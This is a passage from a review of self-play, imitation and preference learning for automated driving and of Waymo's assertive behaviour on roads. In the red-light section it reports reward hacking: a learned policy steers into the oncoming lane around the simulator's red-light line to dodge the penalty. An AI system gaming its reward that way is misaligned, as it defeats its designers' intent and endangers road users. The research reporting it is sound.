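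Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found similar limits. In their simulation, cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. Collisions depended only partly on a driver's own caution. In 49% of crashes, at least one of the two cars had a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, compared with 19% expected from random pairing. If one driver was reckless, the other's weight made little difference. The 3 million km between incidents in Gigaflow is therefore probably due in large part to the caution of surrounding drivers.

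Reward conditioning lets a developer choose how strongly a driver avoids collisions and red lights. A prudent driver also slows down for a child on the kerb, but if the reward has no term for this, no choice of weights will reliably produce it.

### Testing for traffic rules in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia eventually want to use a self-play policy in a real car there. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each run covers a 200 by 200 metre area with 32 vehicles, up to 48 additional stationary ones, and pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths. The reward resembles Gigaflow's. It penalises crossing a red light but has no term for stop lines or for giving way to pedestrians. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team treated both as requiring vehicles to yield.

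The researchers then built test scenes on the same map and observed how one of their two models drove with all its reward weights set to the maximum.

The policy nearly always turned from the correct lane. In the 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane before a turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. It usually moved over almost at once before right turns, but before left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds ahead. The rule of turning from the correct lane may not have emerged entirely from self-play. The training routes follow the legal connections between lanes, so the waypoints already contained some information about where to turn from.

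The results were very different for priority at junctions, where the policy did not consistently make the side-road car give way. In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and the car behind the stop line in 41%. A coin toss would produce a split at least this uneven about a fifth of the time. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in just one scene, where the side-road car yielded only when its line was hidden. The policy evidently used something other than the line to decide which car went first.

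A simple game shows why training left this open. The scores are invented, with the side-road car's score first.

| | Main-road car goes | Main-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Side-road car goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Side-road car waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

When a side-road car meets a main-road car, either one can wait while the other goes. In both outcomes, neither car can improve its score by changing its choice alone. The law requires the side-road car to wait, but self-play rewards both outcomes equally, so the cars can settle on one using any cue they both respond to in the same way, such as which of them is slightly ahead. This works as long as the other car uses the same cue, but a human driver on the main road expects the side-road car to wait. In 59% of the test scenes the side-road car went first, which was safe because the main-road car was driven by another copy of the policy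 and slowed down.

The policy also broke the rule at stop signs in CARLA, the simulator used in many of the earlier studies. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of these violations. In 62% of them, the policy didn't stop when there was no other car it needed to deal with, which a yield sign would have permitted. In 24% it stopped for another car, but before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

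At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in front of the crosswalk in only 14% of cases and drove over it behind the pedestrian in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count both as yielding, for a total of 85%. In the remaining 15%, the car drove across in front of the pedestrian.

Passing behind someone avoids a collision if that person keeps walking. The pedestrians in training and in this test all followed fixed paths, so none of them could hesitate, turn back or be frightened by an approaching car. On a real street, whether passing behind counts as giving way would also depend on the car's speed and how much room it left. The policy has even less to learn from when a pedestrian is still waiting, because it is not penalized for driving past if the person stays on the kerb.

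### Driving around a red light

The Tartu policy was penalized for crossing red lights in training but still ran many of them in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 violations and attribute about 84% of them to a mismatch between two definitions. In training, the policy lost points if any part of the car touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA records a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. Even for a rule as precise as stopping at a red light, a program needs a definition of when a car has passed the light.

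The remaining 16% were reward hacking. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that leads into the junction. The policy learned to steer into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and enter the junction without a penalty for the red light. At the weights used in the tests, the penalty is about 0.25 points per second for driving against the traffic and 1 point for crossing the red line. A two-second detour therefore incurs about half the penalty of crossing the line, even though on a real road it would break two rules instead of one.

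This differs slightly from the norm avoidance that Alcaraz described, in which a learner brings about a real exception to a rule. Here the policy found a path that the simulator's version of the rule did not cover, and no exception applied. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction itself on a red light, which would close this gap. Designers can do this only for gaps they find, and finding this one took hours of watching recordings from a different simulator.

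Gigaflow's policy had less than 2% as many red-light violations on the same CARLA tests, although its lights and penalties worked in much the same way, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell. They do not know why it had so few. Their models have about 600,000 adjustable numbers, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, but their early experiments suggested that size made little difference. The gap in experience is larger, since the Tartu model they inspected had trained on 57 years of driving and Gigaflow's on 9,500. Gigaflow also trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. More training might have made the detour less attractive, for example because the detour leads to more head-on encounters, but nobody has tested this.

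### Policies that know only their own copies

More training does not fix every weakness. Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic, and filled them with different kinds of drivers. One kind followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. They tested self-play policies at intervals during training, up to 100 billion steps.

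A policy trained with a simple reward had an at-fault collision rate close to zero throughout training when it drove among copies of itself. The rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed the formula, and it did not fall steadily with more training. Adding comfort and lane-keeping to the reward widened the gap. The simpler policy caused the most collisions among recorded cars, which replay a human driver's past movements and do not react to other cars. This test is harsh because a real driver would often brake, but it shows how much the policy had come to rely on others to adjust.

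*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play come from games like chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a player with the best strategy against the strongest opponent is also safe against a weaker one. Driving doesn't have this property, because a policy can be perfectly adapted to traffic in which the car slightly ahead goes first and still crash among drivers who follow the signs.

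The Tartu policy had a related problem in CARLA. It sometimes pulled out to pass the vehicle ahead while another car was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved, so the policy's car stayed blocked.

Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's reward conditioning an effective remedy because it exposes the policy to many driving styles, but they note that it takes an enormous amount of training. They propose an alternative that needs less training, in which a rule-based planner drives and the learned policy takes over only when the planner finds no acceptable path. This combination raised the score among formula-driven cars from 45 to 57 out of 100.

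The variety of the traffic may matter more than self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared two policies trained in the same mixed traffic, one controlling only its own car and the other also controlling up to ten of the surrounding cars. The second, self-play policy showed no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

These weaknesses can also spread to other systems. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with Gigaflow's method, then trained a second network, which drives from camera images, to reproduce its paths. In a realistic simulator, the second network matched or outperformed systems trained on human driving. Because it learned by copying the first, it is likely to follow whatever conventions the first developed.

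### Repairs from late 2026

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 address the most obvious failures. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a reward-conditioned policy trained for 100 billion steps. On Distelzweig and colleagues' busy scenes, the policy's main problem was hesitation. With normal weights, it ran out of time in 23.1% of cases and caused a collision in only 3.8%.

The method goes back to a moment before the failure and tries again with a different driving style. The policy's estimates of future reward help to choose the moment, which should be late enough to be relevant but early enough to change the outcome. From there, the same network drives on with five sets of weights, from cautious to aggressive. A retry counts as a success only if the car reaches its goal without a collision and without causing another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so earlier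 than it otherwise would have. If the retry succeeds again in a second run with new random choices, the policy learns to drive that way with its normal weights.

This fixed 45.9% of the timeouts, compared with 4.9% for the same amount of additional self-play, and it improved the score in all eight kinds of traffic. A drive scores zero if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision, and otherwise earns up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The table compares this remedy with simpler ones.

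| Policy | Score, normal weights | At-fault collisions | Score, aggressive weights | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 3.75% | 69.9 | 4.38% |
| More self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% | 69.5 | 3.12% |
| Trained to copy its aggressive style | 65.4 | 4.46% | 66.2 | 5.08% |
| Trained to copy its cautious style | 61.2 | 1.86% | 68.9 | 2.20% |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

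Making the original policy more aggressive gets it through more scenes but also causes more collisions. CounterPlay avoids most of this trade-off, apparently because the policy learns to be assertive in the situations where that works. Adjusting to the situation is closer to prudence than a fixed level of caution is, and it is directly relevant to the duty not to impede traffic.

It still measures that duty crudely. Each scene lasts about nine seconds, so some drivers who timed out might have gone a moment later. The check on other vehicles covers collisions and leaving the road, but not hard braking, so a retry can pass even if the car forces its way in. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how the finished policy affects the cars around it. And because the benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs, a higher score is not evidence that the policy obeys them.

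*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces scripted pedestrians with ones that learn alongside vehicles and cyclists. Each of the three groups has its own way of moving and its own reward, whereas Gigaflow's pedestrians are essentially very small vehicles with the same rewards as cars. SHRED's pedestrians lose points for walking in the road, which encourages them to use pavements and crosswalks and to wait at the kerb, but they can still cross elsewhere. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

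To test whether this helps the car, Chang and colleagues trained another policy with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On 80 difficult scenes with jaywalkers, roadworks and accident sites, the full version scored 67.5 and the other 54.2. On a broader set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.1 and 66.7, so the benefit was concentrated where cars have to deal with other road users. The pedestrians also developed a convention of walking in groups and in the same direction as their neighbours. They did this more as the simulated streets filled up, although each was rewarded only for its own progress and safety.

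SHRED has not solved right-of-way, however. Chang and colleagues warn that "richer right-of-way conventions and traffic rules" may not emerge if the simulator and the rewards leave them out.

### Rules that collisions cannot teach

In these experiments, self-play teaches a rule most reliably when breaking it hurts the driver who breaks it. Cars learn to slow down when their paths cross, to merge where a lane ends, and to keep out of the way of someone who is already walking across the road. They learn this without anyone specifying thresholds, and the policies can adapt to speeds and gaps that no rule covers. Self-play thus succeeds for the part of qualitative traffic law that concerns not hitting people.

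Other rules are arbitrary because the opposite rule would work just as well if everybody followed it. The side road could have priority over the main road, and traffic could keep left instead of right. Training a policy to avoid collisions therefore does not favour the local version. In Gigaflow and in Tartu, cars keep to the correct side because the map gives each lane a direction and the reward favours following it. Some Gigaflow drivers whose reward gives lane direction a low weight drive against the traffic. The Tartu policy had no comparable reward for stop lines and did not learn what they mean.

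Some rules have a purpose but aren't learned from collisions, such as giving way to a waiting pedestrian and not holding up the cars behind. They benefit someone other than the driver, and each driver in these simulations is rewarded only for its own journey. Designers can add other road users' interests to the reward, as Killing and colleagues did for oncoming cars on a narrow street. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross.

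Researchers have not found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a junction. If a side-road car slows a little and a main-road car passes a second ahead of it, the side-road car may have given way or may just have arrived later. A reward for yielding would need to separate these cases, which brings back the difficulty of defining a qualitative rule. Recordings of human drivers show which convention people follow, without anyone having to define it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds as little as 30 minutes of such recordings to self-play.

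## Learning driving conventions from people

Human driving can supply the conventions that a hand-written reward leaves out. A policy can copy recorded actions, or a program can infer a reward that would explain them. Developers can also ask people to compare drives, or penalise a policy trained by self-play for straying from a model of human driving. A policy trained in any of these ways reflects what people do or prefer, which may differ from what the law requires.

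### Copying actions without their causes

Imitation learning copies what a driver did but not why, and the same action can have several causes. When a recorded car stops at a junction, the network may learn to stop for the red light or for the stopped car in front, since both explanations fit most recordings. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out that recorded paths alone do not identify the light or stop line that governs the right action. It also describes policies that stop well but fail to set off again, because recordings contain few moments when a car starts from rest. To address these problems, it trains the network to output the state of the light and the stop line as well as a path.

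*Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) warns that a policy trained by imitation can learn shortcuts. Its policy imitates the vehicles around the expert driver as well as the expert, which provides more varied examples, since an expert waiting at a red light demonstrates very little. However, the drivers of those vehicles were not selected for their skill or obedience to the law.

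### Inferring a reward from driving

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers act as if they were maximising an unknown reward, and searches for a reward that makes their recorded driving probable. At the self-driving company Motional, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, used this method to choose between possible paths. A search program first simulates many sequences of speeding up and slowing down and keeps the most promising ones. A neural network then gives each remaining path *i* a score zᵢ, and the model's probability that a human would choose it is

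P(path i) = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(z) over all the paths)

If three paths score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training compares the paths with what an expert driver did in the same situation and raises the score of the path closest to the expert's. On the road, the car takes the path with the highest score. The search mainly handles safety and progress, while the learned score determines, for example, whether the car slows down gradually or abruptly.

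Tomov and colleagues trained the scoring network on 1,360 hours of expert driving and tested the system on more than 500 miles of roads around Las Vegas. The safety driver had to take over several times when testing an earlier system, which used a similar learned score but generated paths in a simpler way. Most of the paths it generated involved too much braking or acceleration for the situation, and good scoring helps little when every path is bad. The newer system focuses on following a lane and keeping a distance, so its results provide less evidence about negotiating with other drivers.

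An inferred reward is also ambiguous. A driver recorded slowing before a crossing may be looking out for pedestrians, avoiding a fine or protecting the car's suspension on a raised surface. All three motives fit the recording, but only the first gives the driver a reason to slow at a flat crossing with no police nearby.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how much a person weighs other people's outcomes against their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

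utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

At 0° a driver is egoistic and considers only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs their own reward and the other person's equally. At 90° the driver is altruistic and considers only the other person's reward. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other person's loss. Killing and colleagues' cooperativeness *c*, used on a narrow street, expresses the same idea on another scale, where *c* = 0.5 is equivalent to 45°.

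Suppose a driver can keep going or slow down to let an oncoming car turn left across the road. The rewards are invented.

| Choice | Own reward | Other driver's reward | Utility at 0° | Utility at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Yield | 7 | 9 | 7 | 11.3 |

The driver loses 3 points by yielding and the other car gains 7, so the driver's choice switches from going, as the egoistic driver does, to yielding, as the prosocial driver does, at φ of about 23°, where tan(φ) = 3/7.

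An automated car can't observe this angle directly, so Schwarting and colleagues estimate it by predicting how a driver would move for each of several angles and favouring those whose predictions match the driver's actual path. They learned the underlying rewards from motorway recordings by inverse reinforcement learning, then tested the predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lane. Treating them as egoistic drivers who respond to each other reduced the squared position error by 5%, and continually updating each driver's angle reduced it by 25%.

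In one of these merges, the driver in the main lane first left no room, dropped back to let the other car in, then closed the gap. The estimated angle went from egoistic to prosocial and back within seconds, so it is a better description of how someone is driving at a given moment than of their character.

### Learning from comparisons

In preference learning, people watch two drives and say which is better. A program then fits a reward R to their answers, commonly with the formula

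P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If 73% of people prefer drive A to drive B, A's reward should be about 1 point higher than B's. If 95% prefer it, the difference should be about 3 points. The policy then trains on this reward as it would on a hand-written one. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) mentions one project that used human feedback to refine simulated traffic and another that derived preferences from recorded driving to avoid the cost of human raters. The cheaper method loses one of the main advantages of asking people, which is that they can judge drives nobody has recorded and prefer better driving than their own.

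People's stated preferences go beyond avoiding crashes. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asked how an automated car should move. The answers differed significantly from mere collision avoidance, and participants were willing to accept risk themselves to benefit other road users. Someone who rolls through stop signs might still want an automated car to stop. But raters can judge only what they see, and an overhead replay may not show that a car frightened a pedestrian.

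### Keeping self-play close to a human model

The remaining method trains a policy by self-play but penalises it for driving unlike people. Developers first train a human model by imitation and then keep it fixed. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, give the objective as the expected total, over all time steps t, of

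γᵗ × reward − λ × D

Here γ is the usual discount, applied only to the reward. D is the divergence between the human model and the policy, and λ is the weight on that divergence. If h(a) is the probability that the human model would take action *a* in the current situation, and π(a) is the probability that the policy would, then

D = sum over all actions of h(a) × ln(h(a)/π(a))

If the human model waits at a junction with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, a policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. A policy that waits half the time has a divergence of 0.37, and one that waits a tenth of the time has a divergence of 1.76.

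The reward trains the policy to arrive without crashing, and the divergence penalty pushes it to do so the way people do. In the junction game from the previous section, nothing in self-play favoured having the side-road car wait. If people nearly always wait there, even a small penalty can lead the policy to do the same.

When the weight λ is zero, training is ordinary self-play, and the policy drifts steadily away from human driving. If λ is too small, the policy drifts more slowly but can still settle on its own conventions. If it is too large, the policy copies the human model's mistakes along with its conventions. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's experiments, cars left the road more often as λ increased. At λ = 0.06, the average distance from the human drivers' paths was 60% shorter than in ordinary self-play, while the share of cars reaching their goals was about one percentage point lower.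 In new scenes with replayed human traffic, collisions fell from 27.3% to 14.7%.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

That experiment trained on only 200 scenes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a much larger scale. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no terms for comfort, lane keeping or giving way. They trained models of human driving on 10 minutes to 30 hours of data, then ran self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with λ set to 0.075. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

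Each policy was tested on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded movements. The comparison method, SMART, learns mainly by imitation.

| Training | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human model | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human model | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
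| Self-play with human model | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Training with thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. The model of human driving, used alone, reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of the scenes. The policy learned most of its skill from self-play, and the recordings mainly changed its driving style. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

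The cars also rushed less, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, up from 3.8 with self-play alone. Discounting favours the fastest possible arrival, whereas people usually want to arrive on time. In videos, the policies with a human model kept more distance, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions.

Besides the 30 minutes, the method took road maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded nine-second scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. With only ten such scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%.

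Replayed traffic also can't react to the car. In 200 particularly interactive scenes, the human model reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% when other road users were replayed, and from 3.8% to 2.8% when other cars adjusted their speed by a formula. The second reduction is small enough to be partly chance. The policy's inputs include lanes, road edges and other road users but no traffic lights or signs, so the study doesn't test whether the policy obeys signals. It is still good evidence that a little human data improves coordination.

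### A stronger human model

Chang and colleagues' system, SPACeR, uses a much larger human model, trained on the full Waymo dataset. At each step, the model assigns every road user a probability for each of 200 short movements. The policy receives a penalty for diverging from these probabilities and can also receive a reward for each action equal to the logarithm of that action's probability under the human model.

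Chang and colleagues intended the policies mainly as realistic traffic for testing other driving systems. On a benchmark that measures realism by comparing simulated movements with recorded ones, where 1 is the best possible score, their policy scored 0.741. Self-play alone scored 0.710, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method 0.716, and the large model of human driving 0.766. Chang and colleagues' policy has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the large model and simulates traffic roughly ten times as fast.

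The divergence penalty produced nearly all of the improvement. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with the reward for reaching a goal and the reward for probable actions scored 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 of ordinary self-play. A policy trained with the goal reward and the divergence penalty scored 0.73. Rewarding probable actions makes the policy favour the single most common movement, but people in the same situation do different things, and the divergence penalty preserves that variety.

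A high realism score does not imply good driving. Chang and colleagues found that when sensor errors make a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, the benchmark gives higher scores to policies that repeat the error. It also gave a low score to a car that continued safely along the road where the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

### Rewarding the norms themselves

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, argue that designers should measure the norms behind people's behaviour rather than just copy the behaviour. They had 96 people play a two-player game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths. Players can change only their speed. Each starts with 50 points, loses some for speeding up or slowing down, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision leaves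 the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

From 3,456 encounters, Yang and colleagues identified three features of successful coordination:

- Outcome predictability means that it soon becomes clear who will go first. They measure it by the entropy of a network's forecast, which is zero when the outcome is certain and about 1.6 bits when pedestrian first, vehicle first and collision are equally likely.
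- Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other yields, so that their social value orientations add up to about 90°. A lower sum means that both are pushing ahead, and a higher one that both are holding back.
- Advantage awareness means that the player who is closer or faster tends to go first.

They then trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The first, a task-only agent, was rewarded only for its own progress and score, and its estimated probability of collision settled at about 0.15. The second also had rewards meant to encourage the three norms, and its estimated probability of collision fell to about 0.05. The second agent's orientation and its opponent's added up to about 90°, compared with 75° for the task-only agent. In games against other programs, the task-only agent scored fairly well but left its opponents with lower scores.

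The comparison does not isolate the effect of the norms, however, because the second agent's reward also doubled the weight on collision risk, which could account for some of the improvement. That reward adds terms for uncertainty, value alignment and the two players' combined welfare, but no separate term for advantage. Neither agent played against people.

Yang and colleagues tested the norms with people by writing them into instructions for a language model, training a small, fast network to reproduce the model's decisions, and having 24 new participants play against the network. The combined score was 43% higher than when two humans played each other. In games between programs, networks trained to imitate the human players did worse than this one. The network trained on only the most successful encounters did even worse than the one trained on all of them, apparently because its training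 data included no recoveries from a bad start.

### When common practice breaks the law

People speed, roll through stop signs and push into queues, and a policy that learns from them may do the same. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them, and suggest that an automated car could also become more competitive when it merges. But Dutch law requires merging drivers to give way. In Yang and colleagues' game, the player driving the vehicle tended to go first even when neither player had a head start. The instructions encouraged that player to be more assertive because they had less to lose in a collision, but the Highway Code's hierarchy of road users requires drivers to take more care.

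Reinforcement learning can correct human errors, but only those that reduce the reward. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's data, replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of noise in the recordings. The trained policy did so in only 2% to 4% of cases because leaving the road prevented it from reaching its goal. In these simulations, a rolling stop at an empty junction doesn't prevent the car from reaching its goal and brings the reward slightly sooner, so the reward and the human model both steer the policy towards it.

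How a designer measures divergence also matters. Suppose people stop fully at 70% of stop signs and roll through the rest, while a policy stops at 99%. The formula above gives this lawful policy a divergence of 0.78, mostly because it rarely rolls through stop signs and people often do. SPACeR swaps the roles of the policy and the human model in the formula, which gives a divergence of 0.31 in this example. That version mainly penalises actions that people rarely take, so it leaves a policy freer to drop a common bad habit.

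Choosing which drivers to copy also helps. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues copied only expert drivers of Waymo's cars, partly because they couldn't be sure how well anyone else drove. But removing every imperfect drive could also remove examples of recovering from mistakes, which were missing when Yang and colleagues trained a network only on the best players.

Differences between cities create another problem. Suppose drivers stop for 90% of waiting pedestrians in one city and 30% in another. A model trained equally on both, with no input identifying the city, will stop for about 60%, which matches neither. Training on local recordings would fix the mismatch, but a car trained on them in the second city would drive past most waiting pedestrians.

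Breaking the letter of the law is sometimes safer, or is what other drivers expect. Crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van may be safer than waiting behind it, and Prakken considered it socially acceptable to match a line of cars travelling slightly above the limit. Unexpected caution can also cause trouble. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving automated cars, in which human drivers had hit the automated car from behind in 57% of cases. They attribute many of these crashes to unexpected behaviour by the automated car. That figure alone doesn't justify breaking a rule, because it doesn't show how often the automated car was obeying a rule that human drivers ignore, and because the driver behind has a duty to leave enough room to stop.

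To distinguish useful departures from traffic rules from bad habits, researchers need evidence about their consequences. They could first measure how often a policy and the drivers it copied depart from each rule. *RedLight-VLA* proposes suitable measures for real recordings, including how often a car overshoots the stop line at a red light and its speed when it reaches the line. Researchers could then run each scene twice, with and without the departure, among road users who react and are sometimes inattentive. Rolling through a stop sign is a bad habit if it only saves the driver two seconds and gives a late-arriving cyclist less time to react. There is a case for allowing drivers to cross a solid line if doing so reduces hard braking and near misses without putting oncoming traffic at risk.

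The claim that other drivers expect a departure from the rules should be tested separately. If drivers expect a rolling stop, those behind should brake hard more often when a car stops fully than when one rolls through the same junction in similar traffic. For speeding, researchers would have to weigh any reduction in overtaking and tailgating against the longer stopping distance. Braking distance is 21% longer at 55 km/h than at 50 km/h. None of the studies of self-play with a human model made these comparisons.

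Designers can also keep precise rules out of the part that learns from people. A system like TreeIRL could discard unlawful paths during its search, then use its learned score to choose the most human-like of the rest. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) warns that filtering a learned planner's paths afterwards adds computation and can fail in unfamiliar situations. A strict filter would also leave the car stuck behind the broken-down van, so designers would have to add an exception for each justified departure from the rules.

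## How automated cars treat rules and custom on public roads

On public roads, outsiders see only the manoeuvre and sometimes hear the company's explanation, whereas researchers running a simulation study know the reward and can check what it encourages. A car that edges into a queue may have picked up the behaviour through reinforcement learning or by imitating human drivers, or an engineer may have changed a setting by hand. Researchers at Waymo and Nvidia have published driving policies trained partly by reinforcement learning, but a published policy may not be the one in the cars, and a deployed system has many other parts.

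Waymo rarely explains its cars' behaviour publicly in this much detail. Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* reports that David Margines, a director of product management at the company, described human specialists who drive the cars to train them and who must obey every traffic law while getting passengers to their destinations in a reasonable time. That suggests the cars learn partly from human driving, but other accounts mention only software updates. The incidents below therefore show how deployed systems treat rules and custom, but they can seldom be traced to a particular training method.

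### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

Waymo's robotaxis used to be extremely polite, for example letting the other car go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that this has changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco's busy traffic, where cars that are too passive become disruptive. Google's slow prototype had caused the same problem in Mountain View ten years earlier.

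Jennifer Jeffries, a regular Waymo passenger, was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She now thinks Waymo's cars manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes pass other vehicles more closely than a person would.

Ludwick defended the change by pointing out that two rules can conflict. Drivers may not cross a double yellow line, but they also should not obstruct traffic. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to get past, and Waymo's cars now do this too. Unlike Bogdoll and colleagues' simulated car, Waymo's cars have to determine on their own when this exception applies, and Ludwick did not explain how they do it.

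Starting to roll at a crosswalk before a pedestrian has finished crossing follows custom rather than resolving a conflict between rules. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco engineering professor who has studied Waymo's cars for years, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a ride in which the car did this. Most human drivers do the same even if it is technically against the rules, according to SFist, which summarised the Chronicle's report. Riggs said he was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" from the cars.

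Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo surprised him by accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. Moving off that early saves the passenger only a second or two and leaves less margin if the pedestrian turns back. The Tartu policy also reduces this margin when it drives behind pedestrians.

Other incidents are harder to defend as custom. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn at a junction with a no-U-turn sign. They switched on their lights and the car pulled over. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. The officers could not issue a ticket because California law at the time did not let them cite a car without a driver. Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.

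Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents. The system may have missed the sign in San Bruno, used an incorrect map, or given the ban too little weight against a shorter route, and only the last would be assertive driving.

Such reports show that a behaviour occurs but not how often. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that mileage, a mistake made once every 100,000 miles would happen about 20 times a week.

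### Whether assertive cars are more predictable

Waymo says the change also made its cars safer. Margines said the company had expected a trade-off between obeying every law and getting passengers to their destinations promptly, but did not find one. "Being an assertive driver means that you’re more predictable," he said, because the car does what people expect of other drivers. SFist noted that it had not seen the data behind this claim.

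The argument is plausible for crashes in which a human driver hits an automated car from behind. These made up 57% of the Californian cases that Schwarting and colleagues mentioned. If Margines is right, they should become rarer as automated cars become more assertive.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is supported by car insurers, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers read the crash descriptions that companies must send to the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often.

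These results are compatible with the 57% figure because that figure is a share of crashes, not a rate. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have 10 crashes over a certain distance, and in 3 of them another vehicle hits them from behind. With the reductions that Teoh and colleagues found, Waymo's cars would have 3.2 crashes over the same distance, and would be hit from behind in 1.8 of them. The share of crashes from behind would rise from 30% to 56%, even though there would be 40% fewer of them. A high share of such crashes therefore doesn't by itself mean that a car's behaviour confuses the drivers behind it.

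The comparison supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less than people do. It doesn't test Margines' claim, because it compares Waymos with human drivers, not assertive Waymos with cautious ones. The cars might have had fewer crashes if they had stayed cautious. A direct test would compare software versions on the same streets at the same times of day and also count events that never become crashes, such as hard braking by the driver behind or a pedestrian stepping back from a car that has started to roll.

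One study, by Hunter College and the non-profit Open Plans, instead found Waymo's cars more dangerous overall than New York's human-driven cabs, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026). However, Waymo had driven fewer miles in the city than the cabs, and a few crashes can change the rate considerably when total mileage is low.

### How other drivers respond

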